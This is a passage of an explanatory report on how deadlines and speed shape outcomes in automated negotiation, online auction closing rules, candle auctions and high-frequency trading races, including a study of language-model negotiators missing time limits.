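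A final offer is harder to answer than to make, because even a slow agent can prepare one in advance. The agent receiving it may not have expected it, and has to read it and decide what to do before time runs out. That agent could protect itself by deciding beforehand which prices it would accept and having simple software answer in the last few seconds.

Negotiators have less reason to wait if they don't know when the talks will end. *Optimism, deadline effect, and stochastic deadlines* attributes last-minute agreement to each side's optimism about its own bargaining power. In that model, the delay disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers in very quick succession.

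### Conceding on a schedule

Programmers had a simple way to handle deadlines long before language models. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, published a set of bargaining rules in 1998 for software that buys and sells services. Their example was the telecoms company BT, where agents for different departments negotiated over the work needed to quote a customer a price for a network. Under the time-based rule, an agent starts with an ambitious offer and reaches its limit exactly at its deadline. The fraction of the way it has moved by time t is

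α(t) = k + (1 − k)·(t/tmax)^(1/β)

Here tmax is the agent's deadline, k sets its opening offer, and β sets how early it gives ground. A buyer whose acceptable prices run from a minimum to a maximum offers

minimum + α(t)·(maximum − minimum)

and a seller moves down its own range in the same way. An agent accepts when the offer it has just received is better for its principal than the one it is about to send.

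If β is below 1, the agent concedes very little until the deadline is near, which Faratin and colleagues call a Boulware tactic. If β is above 1, the agent concedes most of its range early, which they call a Conceder tactic.

For example, in a three-minute negotiation over the bike with k set to zero, a stubborn buyer's agent (β = 0.2) starts at $30 and can go up to $80, while a yielding seller's agent (β = 2) starts at $80 and can go down to $30.

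| Time left | Buyer's agent offers | Seller's agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | $30.00 | $80.00 |
| 135 seconds | $30.05 | $55.00 |
| 90 seconds | $31.56 | $44.64 |
| 60 seconds | $36.58 | $39.18 |
| 54 seconds | $38.40 | $38.17 |

They agree on about $38 with 54 seconds left, and the buyer gets more than four fifths of the surplus. Two yielding agents or two stubborn ones would have agreed on $55, the yielding pair after 45 seconds and the stubborn pair with only 23 seconds left.

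Stubbornness therefore works well against a yielding opponent, but it is risky when both sides try it. With β at 0.02, one of the values that Faratin and colleagues plot, the offers of two stubborn agents in a three-minute negotiation would not meet until 2.5 seconds before the deadline. If each reply takes ten seconds, the agents will probably miss a deal that both wanted. The paper assumes that messages arrive without delay, which is reasonable for its business setting, where offers are infrequent, but not for talks this short.

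Speed does not appear in the formula, so a faster agent sends more offers along the same curve. Each agent's own deadline does affect the price. A buyer with a shorter deadline than the seller pays more, however fast it sends offers. If both agents concede at a steady rate (β = 1) and the buyer has 90 seconds while the seller has 180, they settle at $63.33 instead of $55.

Faratin and colleagues also let an agent move its deadline as conditions change. A buyer's agent can hold out longer against each seller when it is talking to more of them, but it has to concede sooner the longer the conversations last. They also describe rules for copying the opponent's concessions, and an agent can combine the rules and change the mix over time. Negotiation software from TU Delft uses the same time-based curve, with a special setting for a "Hardliner" that never concedes.

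### A competition against the clock

Since 2010, researchers have entered negotiating programs in the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Its organisers had to decide whether to limit the number of offers or the time. If only offers are limited, a program can think for as long as it likes and always knows how many turns are left, whereas under a time limit every calculation uses up some of the time left to negotiate.

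The organisers of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition chose to limit negotiations by real time rather than by number of rounds. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*, explain that agents therefore can't know how many rounds they will get, because they don't know how long an opponent needs to compute a counteroffer. The competition needed some limit, since an agent with unlimited time could learn its opponent's preferences by trying a huge number of proposals. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, add that real negotiations seldom run for a fixed number of rounds, and the time they take depends on how much the agents have to compute.

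In 2010, each agent had its own three minutes, as with a chess clock. An agent also had to track its opponent's remaining time, or the opponent might leave without warning. From 2011, both agents shared one three-minute window, so a slow agent used up its opponent's time too.

Under these rules the two programs alternate, so a faster program does not get more turns than its opponent. If one program needs 0.1 seconds per offer and the other needs 1.9, each makes about 90 offers in three minutes. If the slower one also gets down to 0.1 seconds, each makes about 900, which gives both more evidence about what the other wants. The advantage that only the faster program gets is that it can do more analysis in the same time or make its last concession later.

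In some of the 2011 scenarios, the value of a deal also fell over time. The organisers multiplied each side's score by d^t, where t rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. In a scenario about buying a laptop, d was 0.424, so ten seconds of computation lowered both sides' scores by nearly 5%. The number of possible deals ranged from 3 to 390,625, and a program that examined every one would have slowed down badly in the largest scenario.

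The organisers' lessons relate only indirectly to computing speed. Jonker and colleagues report that tough agents did better, that modelling the opponent mattered less than people had thought, and that the simplest modelling techniques worked best. If elaborate modelling adds little, running it on a faster processor probably adds little too. Baarslag and colleagues similarly found that the most adaptive strategies did not necessarily win.

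The competition also ran the programs on the organisers' machines, so entrants could not compete on hardware. The organisers later repeated the 2011 final 30 times on a university computing cluster and got results consistent with the original. The ranking therefore probably did not depend on the particular computers, but the repeats did not test one program running on a faster machine than its opponent.

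### Language models that run out of time

Unlike these programs, a language model has no built-in way to measure how much time has passed. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* tested how much this matters by having two copies of one model negotiate a job offer, one as the employer and the other as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary, holiday and location, and each had a private table of how many points each option was worth. Either could walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

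Each negotiation had a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds, with 100 negotiations at each limit. Every message used up time at a speaking pace of 150 words a minute. The agents knew this but had no clock. In one condition, they were told the limit once, at the start. In the other, each incoming message also began with the number of seconds left.

| Time limit | GPT-5.1, limit stated once | GPT-5.1, with countdown |
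|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

This was the conversational version of GPT-5.1, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The countdown hardly changed what the agents offered. First offers were worth about the same to the two sides combined with or without it, and the total number of words was almost identical. But for an offer of a given value under a given time limit, the odds that the other agent accepted were more than six times as high with the countdown.

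When the limit was five to nine messages in total, the agents closed 98% to 100% of deals. In the timed negotiations without a countdown, they closed 4%, though they exchanged 6.7 messages on average. So they usually had enough turns to reach a deal, but used them to hold out for better terms. The comparison isn't exact, because a turn limit also spares the agents from estimating how much time a long message will take. When they missed a deal, the last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, more than twice the 9,000 points from their alternatives to a deal.

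The pattern held without the artificial speaking pace. When only the software's own running time counted and the limits were shorter, a countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84% with a 30-second limit and from 83% to 96% with a 60-second limit. With two minutes or more, nearly every negotiation succeeded either way. In a second, harder scenario, about hiring an animator, the countdown raised the share from zero to between 3% and 5% under the longest limits.

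### Long messages and long thoughts

Other models varied widely. The next table shows averages over the three limits. The columns for words, reasoning and messages come from the runs without a countdown.

| Model | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message | Messages per negotiation | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 106 | 0 | 5.8 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
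| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48 | 0 | 7.7 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 1,498 | 3.8 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1, chat version | 93 | 65 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 141 | 1,792 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 216 | 61 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 153 | 615 | 3.3 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 142 | 785 | 3.2 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 208 | 0 | 2.9 | 0% | 0% |
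| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 49 | 2,555 | 1.9 | 0% | 3.0% |

Only five of the ten comparisons between the two conditions were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Message counts explain much of the pattern. Every model that averaged fewer than 3.5 messages closed at most 1% of deals without a countdown. GPT-5.1 ran out of turns because it was wordy, and a 216-word message takes 86 seconds to speak.

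Qwen3-8B ran out of time because it spent too long reasoning. The speaking delay did not count reasoning tokens, but the clock kept running while the model produced them. With reasoning on, Qwen sent fewer than two messages per negotiation, and its spoken words took up only about 37 seconds. With reasoning off, it sent nearly eight messages and reached a deal in almost a third of its negotiations. This is the study's most direct evidence that a slow agent loses deals, although turning reasoning off may also have changed which offers the model would accept.

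### Which reminders work

The chat version of GPT-5.1 closed even more deals when the exact countdown at the start of each message was replaced with a note that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The note did not say how much time was left, so at least part of the model's difficulty was in acting on the deadline rather than keeping track of it.

The researchers tried two more cues in May 2026. One repeated the total time limit at every turn, and the other told the agents to estimate the elapsed time before each reply by counting words. They ran new comparisons for each cue because results for the same model had drifted since the first experiments.

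| Model | Cue | Deals without cue | Deals with cue | Deals with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1, chat version | Total limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Total limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1, chat version | Own estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
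| GPT-5-mini | Own estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Estimating the time helped the chat version of GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did, but it did not help GPT-5-mini. Without the speaking delay, GPT-5-mini's share of deals closed at the 240-second limit fell from 98% to 21% when it was told to track the time. The extra calculation may have used up the available time, though the study does not establish the cause. For developers, showing the agent a real clock is safer than asking it to estimate the time, since the countdown raised the share of deals closed for all three models.

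### Would a faster agent have gained?

The study can't show whether a faster agent gains an advantage over a slower one, because both sides always ran the same model under the same rules. When a pair was slow, both agents lost the deal. The study also had no human participants, so it does not show whether people told the time limit only once would have done better. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle time better.

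The study also did not give the countdown to only one side, which would test who benefits from seeing it. The agent that sees the countdown might get a worse price, because it would know that time was short and accept a modest offer while its opponent, unaware of the time left, held out. That agent would still do better than if the deal had failed, but its opponent might get most of the surplus without being faster or more skilful.

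## What did last-second bidding in online auctions show?

Last-second bidding, or sniping, was common on eBay but gained bidders very little. In one experiment with DVDs worth about $14 to the buyer, waiting until the last five seconds gained 18 cents per auction on average. The habit depended on eBay's fixed closing time. On Amazon, where a late bid extended the auction, almost nobody bid in the last minute. eBay's software bid quickly on every buyer's behalf, up to the limit they set, so a buyer who entered their true limit days in advance lost little to faster rivals.

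### Why timing should not matter

eBay uses proxy bidding. A buyer enters the most they would pay, and the site keeps that figure secret and bids for them, going only as high as it must to keep them in the lead. Suppose the folding bike is up for auction at $30 and bids rise in steps of $1. Ann enters $80, and the price stays at $30. Ben then enters $70, so the site raises Ann's bid to $71, and she wins at that price unless someone goes above $80. Economists call this a second-price auction, because the winner pays roughly the second-highest limit.

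Ann's maximum affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If she enters less than $80, she may lose a bike she would gladly have bought, and if she enters more, she may win at a price she regrets. Neither risk depends on when she bids. If Ann and Ben both enter their limits, she pays about $71 whether she bids first or last, however slow her connection is. eBay told users that if they entered their maximum at the start, "the outcome would not be based on time".

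### Why people bid late anyway

This reasoning fails if Ben raises his bid step by step. Suppose he has bid $45 so far but would go up to $70. If Ann enters $80 early, he keeps raising until he reaches $70, and she pays $71. If she enters it five seconds before the close, he has no time to respond, and she pays $46. Even a buyer with a limit of $60 can win this way, though she would have lost if Ben had had time to respond.

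*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) describes other reasons to bid late. A late bid leaves a dishonest seller no time to push up the price under a false name. It also hides what the bidder knows. Antiques experts found that other buyers followed their bids, and one of them complained that an expert who bids early has "authenticated the item for free".

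Bidders may also gain if they all wait, because some late bids never arrive. Ockenfels and Roth model this in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (2006). Suppose two buyers would each pay $80 for the bike, and a last-second bid has an 80% chance of getting through. If both bid early, the winner pays $80 and gains nothing. If both wait, each has a 16% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives and getting the bike for $30. Waiting therefore gives each buyer an average gain of $8, at the seller's expense.

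Some people bid late without any strategy, because they procrastinate or because they find the auction late when search results show the auctions ending soonest first. These habits should be equally common under any closing rule, so comparing late bidding under two different rules can separate them from strategy.

### Hard and soft closes

Amazon also ran auctions at the time, with the same kind of proxy bidding. eBay auctions had a hard close, meaning they ended at a fixed time. Amazon used a soft close, in which a bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes after that bid, and each later bid extended it again. If Ann bid at 11:59 in an auction due to end at noon, Ben had until 12:09 to respond.

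Roth and Ockenfels collected 480 auctions with 2,279 bidders from late 1999 and early 2000, split equally between eBay and Amazon and, within each site, between computers and antiques. The table shows how many auctions received their last bid, or their winning bid, within a given time of the deadline. For Amazon, it uses the deadline that applied just before the bid arrived.

| Time before deadline | eBay, last bid | eBay, winning bid | Amazon, last bid | Amazon, winning bid |
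|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 163 | 131 | 54 | 43 |
| Within ten minutes | 132 | 106 | 28 | 20 |
| Within a minute | 89 | 66 | 1 | 0 |
| Within ten seconds | 29 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 89 eBay auctions with a bid in the last minute, 23 still went to someone who had bid earlier. In those auctions, the winner had already set a maximum bid high enough to beat the last-minute bids and did not have to do anything more.

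Bidders with more past trades bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, although the Amazon effect was only weakly significant. If eBay had simply attracted more people who like to bid late, experience should not have had opposite effects on the two sites. Late bidding on eBay was also more common for antiques, which take more knowledge to value than computers do. There, 59% of antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, compared with 40% of computer auctions. On Amazon, both figures were about 3%.

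The two sites still differed in size and in who used them. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) removed those differences in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* by randomly assigning people in a laboratory to a closing rule. In each auction, two people bid for an imaginary item worth between $6 and $10 to each of them. They bid in rounds until neither wanted to raise, and then each could make one late bid. A hard-close auction ended there, while in a soft-close auction a late bid that got through restarted the rounds.

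| Closing rule | Chance that a late bid arrives | Late bidders, first auction | Late bidders, 18th auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft close | 80% | about 40% | about 10% |
| Hard close | 80% | about 40% | 50% |
| Hard close | 100% | about 40% | 80% |

The closing rule alone was enough to reproduce the pattern from the two websites. The last row also helps explain why people snipe. Sniping was more common when every bid arrived, but it should have been rarer if bidders were waiting in the hope that rivals' bids would get lost. This suggests that they were taking advantage of rivals who raise their bids step by step.

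The soft close also made early prices more informative. Once bidders had experience, the price before any late bids was more than 90% of the final price under the soft close. Under the hard close, it was about 70% when some late bids were lost and less than half when all of them arrived. Sellers earned slightly more under the soft close, and the item went slightly more often to the person who valued it most. Ariely and colleagues warn against assuming the same results on real sites, since the outcome depends partly on how many late bids get lost.

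A soft close has its own drawbacks. Nobody knows in advance when the auction will end, and experts can no longer hide their interest, so they may prefer to buy elsewhere. For these reasons, Roth and Ockenfels did not recommend either rule to sellers in general.

For agents, the extension has to be longer than the slowest bidder needs to reply. Ten minutes would be enough for a language model that takes a minute and a half, but twenty seconds would shut it out and reward speed again. An agent that needs its user's approval might miss even a ten-minute extension.

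### Closing at a random moment

A candle auction is meant to prevent last-second bidding by hiding when the auction will end. Häfner (2021), in *Research Update*, traces the format back to at least 1368 in France. The auctioneer lit a candle, and the highest bidder when it went out won. This worked badly because a candle hardly ever goes out early, so people waited for the flame to flicker and then bid all at once. Some tried to end the auction by coughing the candle out. The diarist Samuel Pepys watched an English candle auction in 1662 and described how bidders "bawl and dispute afterwards who bid the most first".

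The blockchain network Polkadot revived the format in 2021 to sell slots for connecting other blockchains to its own. Polkadot's *How do Parachain Slot Auctions Work?* explains the procedure. For the first 1 day and 18 hours, bidders could make offers with no risk that the auction would end. Bidding then continued for five days, any moment of which could turn out to be the close. After the five days, the software picked the closing moment using a random number that anyone could check. Whoever was leading at that moment won, and later bids didn't count.

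If every moment in those five days is equally likely to be drawn, a bid made ten seconds before the end of the period has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of counting. Bidding an hour earlier raises the chance by less than one percentage point, and bidding a second earlier raises it by about 0.0002 points. A fast agent therefore gains almost nothing over a slow one. If the random period lasted only a minute, bidding a second earlier would add 1.7 points, so the period has to be long compared with the agents' response times.

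The random draw of the closing time also has to be fair, because bids only go up, which gives the seller a reason to cheat by choosing a later time. *Experimental Investigation of Parachain Auctions* (Gehrlein and Häfner, 2021) suggests that candle auctions became rare because true randomness was hard to produce and hard for bidders to verify, which modern cryptography has changed.

Polkadot also chose this format because participants on a blockchain can see a bid before it takes effect, so a technically skilled bidder can react in time to beat a rival's bid. *Theoretical Analysis of Parachain Auctions* (Häfner and Stewart, 2021) examines how a random close affects the slower bidder. In the model, as Häfner summarises it, two bidders take turns in every round, the faster one always moves second, and the winner pays their own bid. With a fixed ending, both wait until the last round, where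 the faster bidder can see the other's bid before bidding.

With a suitable random ending time, the slower bidder raises its bid over time, and the faster one matches it only if it values the item more. The slower bidder learns about its rival and does better than under a fixed ending, and the seller earns more too. When there are many rounds and the auction is equally likely to end in any of them, the result approaches that of a second-price auction, and the bidder who values the item more gets it. Of the work on closing rules, this comes closest to a fast agent competing with a slow one, but it is theoretical and assumes two bidders who play perfectly.

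Laboratory evidence on people favours candle auctions but is limited. *Sudden Termination Auctions* (Füllbrunn and Sadrieh, 2012) found them much faster than hard-close auctions and equally efficient. *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* found that sellers did better in candle auctions when the item was worth the same to everyone but nobody knew exactly how much. The main drawback is that the random ending sometimes comes before the buyer willing to pay the most has bid enough, so the item goes to someone else for less. A buyer can avoid this in a second-price candle auction by entering their true limit at the start, which Gehrlein and Häfner note is the best strategy.

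### What sniping earned

Two field experiments on eBay directly measured the gain from last-second bidding. For *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets* (2006), Ely and Hossain bid on new DVDs in 566 auctions. They chose a value for each film in advance and always bid that amount. In 294 auctions they bid on the first day, and in the other 272 a sniping service placed the bid in the last five seconds.

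After adjusting for differences between the auctions, sniping gained the experimenters about 18 cents per auction, or 1.36% of the value they had set. This estimate is uncertain because it is statistically significant only if the calculation groups the auctions into the two batches in which the experimenters ran them, and two is very few groups for that method. The published version of the study, Ely and Hossain (2009), also describes the gain as small.

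The total effect was small because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Sniping raised the chance of winning by 9 to 13 percentage points, and the highest rival bid was more than a dollar lower, which is consistent with early bids provoking people into raising theirs. But an early bid also kept rivals away. The experimenters faced an average of 2.5 rivals when they bid early and 3.9 when they sniped. Part of that gap is automatic, since an early bid raises the displayed price and shuts out people with low limits. Ely and Hossain attribute the rest to buyers who saw competition and moved to another auction for the same DVD.

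Gray and Reiley (2004), in *Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay*, bought pairs of identical items, such as video games and toy cars, from the same seller. They bid several days early on one item and ten seconds before the close on the other. Across 59 usable pairs, the item with the late bid cost 2.54% less, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.25% less to 4.17% more, so there may have been no gain. They bid close to the retail price and dropped the few pairs in which someone outbid them, so their figure leaves out any increase in the chance of winning, which is where Ely and Hossain found the clearest effect.

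Neither these small gains nor the timing of bids suggests an arms race. In Roth and Ockenfels's eBay sample, 37% of auctions had a bid in the last minute and 12% in the last ten seconds. Gray and Reiley checked 60 laptop auctions about four years later and found almost the same shares, 36.7% and 11.7%. The comparison is rough because the earlier sample also included antiques, but bidders don't seem to have been bidding closer to the deadline over time. Gray and Reiley report that the sniping service eSnipe had 50,000 users when eBay had 65 million.

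Snipers had little reason to race each other, because one gains nothing by bidding later than another. If Ann bids $80 five seconds before the close and Ben bids $70 with one second left, Ann still wins. If they bid the same amount, the earlier bid wins. Sniping a stale quote is different because the first to arrive takes the whole profit.

Reliability mattered more than speed. In September 2000, about 4.5% of eSnipe's late bids failed to go through. At that rate, lost bids would have cost Ely and Hossain about 6 cents per auction, a third of their gain from bidding late. By 2004, their own service missed only 2 of 272 bids.

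Sniping hurt others more. Sellers in the DVD experiment received 31 to 40 cents less when the experimenters sniped, and eBay probably lost customers. *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2015) estimates that being sniped made new buyers 4% to 18% less likely to return.

### A sealed maximum for agents

An agent that takes forty seconds to answer could compete on eBay against one that takes two seconds, as long as it enters its user's true limit in advance as a sealed maximum. The site then raises the agent's bid as soon as a rival bids, up to that limit, and does this at the same speed for everyone. If the slow agent raised its bid step by step instead, a rival could beat it by bidding thirty seconds before the close. Its developer might then pay for a faster model, and rivals would have to bid even later to leave it no time to answer. Entering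 a sealed maximum avoids that race and costs less than faster hardware.

The agent has to get the limit right, though. Ariely and colleagues also tested laboratory auctions with a single sealed bid. These gave the lowest revenue and most often sent the item to someone other than the bidder who valued it most. Beginners bid well below what the item was worth to them and learned that their bids were too low only after losing. With practice, the typical bid rose to the full value. An agent that treats its maximum as an opening offer would also bid too low.

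Whoever holds a bidder's maximum must also keep it secret. If the seller learns that Ann would pay $80, the seller can place a false bid of $79 and take nearly all her gain. Häfner describes this danger for automated bidders on blockchains, where their code and limits are public. Sealing a bid would not protect a buyer whose agent tells the seller its budget, as some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers did.

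It can be difficult to find a neutral party to hold the bids. On a blockchain, the party that assembles the next batch of transactions can read, reorder or leave out bids. Paradigm's *Timing Advantages in Onchain Auctions* (2025) calls this party's timing advantage particularly hard to remove, even with technical fixes for the other problems. A marketplace that runs its own buying agents would have a similar conflict of interest.

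Proxy bidding also handles only one auction at a time. A buyer who wants one bike but leaves an $80 maximum on ten may win several, so an agent has a good reason to wait to bid until it knows how the other auctions ended. In a sale with one buyer and one seller, no second bidder sets the price. A neutral party that knew both limits could tell that a deal was possible, but it would still need a rule for dividing the $50.

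## What did high-frequency trading show about races for speed?

High-frequency trading showed that firms can keep paying to be faster for years without the profits from speed shrinking. Between 2005 and 2011, traders cut how long one recurring price gap typically lasted from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. On the London Stock Exchange in 2015, races to trade at outdated prices made up about a fifth of trading and cost roughly half a penny per £100 traded. Two agents negotiating in private have little to race for, but agents could race in a similar way to accept a posted price that is open to anyone.

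### One race, step by step

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each stock. An incoming order trades with the best-priced offer on the other side, and if several offers have the same price, the one that arrived first trades first. A continuous exchange does this throughout the trading day and handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, even when two arrive almost together.

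Suppose a share is worth $100, and a trading firm offers to buy it at $99.95 and sell it at $100.05. The firm is a market maker, which means it makes money from the gap between those two prices, called the spread. Each time an investor accepts either price, the firm earns 5 cents.

Good news then raises the share's value to $100.50. The offer to sell at $100.05 is now a stale quote, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it. Five rival firms see the same news and send orders to buy. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. If a rival's order arrives first, that rival gains 45 cents a share at the market maker's expense.

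If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker wins the race one time in six. With N rivals, it loses N times out of N + 1. Having the best technology does not protect it, because its rivals have the same technology and there are more of them.

The market maker recovers its losses by widening the spread. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, modelled how far it has to go. Let h be half the spread, J the amount by which news moves the share's value, and k the number of shares that investors trade for each piece of news. If all traders learn everything at the same time, the spread settles where

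k·h = J − h

The left side is what the market maker earns from investors between pieces of news, and the right side is what a successful sniper gains. If news moves the value by 50 cents and investors trade nine shares between pieces of news, h is 5 cents, as in the example.

At that spread, the market maker earns 45 cents from investors and loses an average of 37.5 cents in the race, which leaves 7.5 cents. Each rival wins 45 cents one time in six, which also averages 7.5 cents. If the spread were narrower, the market maker would do better to stop quoting and become a sniper, and if it were wider, a sniper would do better to start quoting and undercut the market maker.

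The number of rivals does not appear in the equation, so investors pay 45 cents for each piece of news whether two firms or twenty are racing. Adding firms only splits that money into smaller shares. Real spreads also cover other costs, including losses to traders who know something the market maker doesn't.

### Why competition does not end the race

Competition usually shrinks profits because a rival can accept a smaller one. A shop that earns $20 on each bike loses customers to a shop that earns $15. Snipers can't compete that way, because the stale quote fixes the price at $100.05. They can only compete by arriving sooner, and the winner still gets 45 cents.

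Budish and colleagues found this pattern in a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the same index of 500 large American companies. When the price of one moves, the other should follow, and until it does, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. These price gaps lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A firm that was fast enough in 2005 would have missed most of the gaps in 2011, but the typical profit per gap stayed about the same. Budish and colleagues estimated that this trade was worth about $75 million a year.

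*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose six equally fast firms share $12 million a year from sniping, and a faster connection costs $1 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and makes $11 million. A firm that doesn't buy it while others do makes nothing. So all six buy it, they are equally fast again, and each makes $1 million instead of $2 million. When an even faster connection comes out, they face the same choice.

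Firms have spent heavily on such connections. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) cites a privately built cable from 2010 that cost $300 million. Microwave links followed, and in 2021 traders were discussing dedicated satellites. Exchanges still advertise speed. In October 2026, *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that a Chicago exchange's cloud tests of its trading system had produced faster round trips suited to high-frequency trading. Later that month, industry executives urged exchanges to look beyond headline latency because they were concerned about resilience as volumes grow and markets move towards trading around the clock (Jakubowski, 2026, *Exchanges warned against relying on headline latency figures*).

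Recent evidence from cryptocurrency markets only partly fits the theory. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked arbitrage made up of several trades in quick succession. On Binance, the delay between the first and second trades was most often 70 to 80 milliseconds early in the data and 0 to 10 milliseconds at the end. The later delay is barely long enough for a message to travel to a trader's server in Tokyo and back. But the profit per sequence fell over the same period, whereas it had held steady in the Chicago and New York data.

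One possible reason is that many of these arbitrageurs start by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it. A rival can then win by posting a better price, which reduces the profit. Traders can't compete this way when they all have to take prices that others have set.

### Counting races in London

The Chicago and New York study covered a single trade. To measure races across a whole market, researchers needed records of the losing orders, which ordinary market data leave out. A sniper's order that arrives too late has nothing to trade with and disappears without changing the list of offers.

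*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used data that Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over. The data included every message to and from traders, including error messages, for the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. There were about 2.2 billion messages in total.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price in the same share at practically the same time. At least one had to be trying to trade, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to react. So if a second message arrived within roughly 200 microseconds of the first, it could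 not have been a response to the first. The researchers calculated this window separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed as close together as messages in a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22% of the trading volume in those shares.

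Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for more than 80% of the losses. The model predicts this pattern when a few firms are about equally fast and everyone else is too slow to compete. Four of the six specialised in sniping. In races, they took about five times as much from other firms' quotes as other firms took from theirs.

Cancellations won only about 10% of races, mainly because market makers seldom tried to cancel in time. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in fewer than 8% of the races that involved their quotes. The researchers' best guess is that by the time these firms realise a quote is stale, they have already received notice that someone has traded against it.

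Slow firms can break even when they quote prices at the same spread that fast firms charge. In the share example, a slow market maker loses every race, so it earns 45 cents from investors and loses 45 cents to snipers. Aquilina and colleagues showed that this holds generally in the model. In London, firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume that traders took in races.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. Total profits came to £42 for every £1 million traded, or £53 for every £1 million traded outside races. Investors paid around £320 per £1 million in trading costs, measured as the difference between the price they got and the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Aquilina and colleagues therefore estimate that eliminating races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. This assumes market makers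 would pass on the whole saving, as they do in the model.

The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| Definition of a race | Races per day, average FTSE 100 share | Share of all trading volume | Profit per £1 million traded | Implied cut in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | £20 | 7% |
| Main definition | 537 | 21% | £42 | 17% |
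| Within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | £60 | 28% |
| Within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | £74 | 42% |

The longer windows include slower firms that may have been racing each other, but may also include firms reacting to different news. On the main definition, races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain. Applying the same rate to share trading worldwide gives $4.8 billion for 2018, and the other definitions give between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. These global figures are rough because other countries' exchanges work differently. They also exclude bonds, currencies and futures, where races may be common too.

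*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found similar timing in data from the Chicago exchange CME, with separate transactions only microseconds apart. It calls races the leading hypothesis, but the data can't confirm this. The exchange's public feed leaves out failed attempts, and the clusters could also come from traders reacting to each other or from the way the exchange processes orders.

### What fast trading does well

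Fast trading also has benefits. Defenders say it makes markets more liquid, meaning investors can trade quickly at a good price, and gets news into prices sooner. A 2011 study by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld supports them, finding that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has clearly cut costs, but note that most of the fall seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds.

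The strongest recent evidence comes from *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026), which estimates separately how much fast firms trade by posting prices for others to accept and how much they trade by accepting other people's prices. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues used Nasdaq records that identify high-frequency traders in 120 stocks to train a machine-learning model to recognise the same activity from public data. They then applied the model to 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023.

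| One standard deviation more of | Spread | Information that traders gather before earnings news |
|---|---|---|
| Fast firms posting prices | 28% lower | 9% more |
| Fast firms accepting prices | 38% higher | 18% less |

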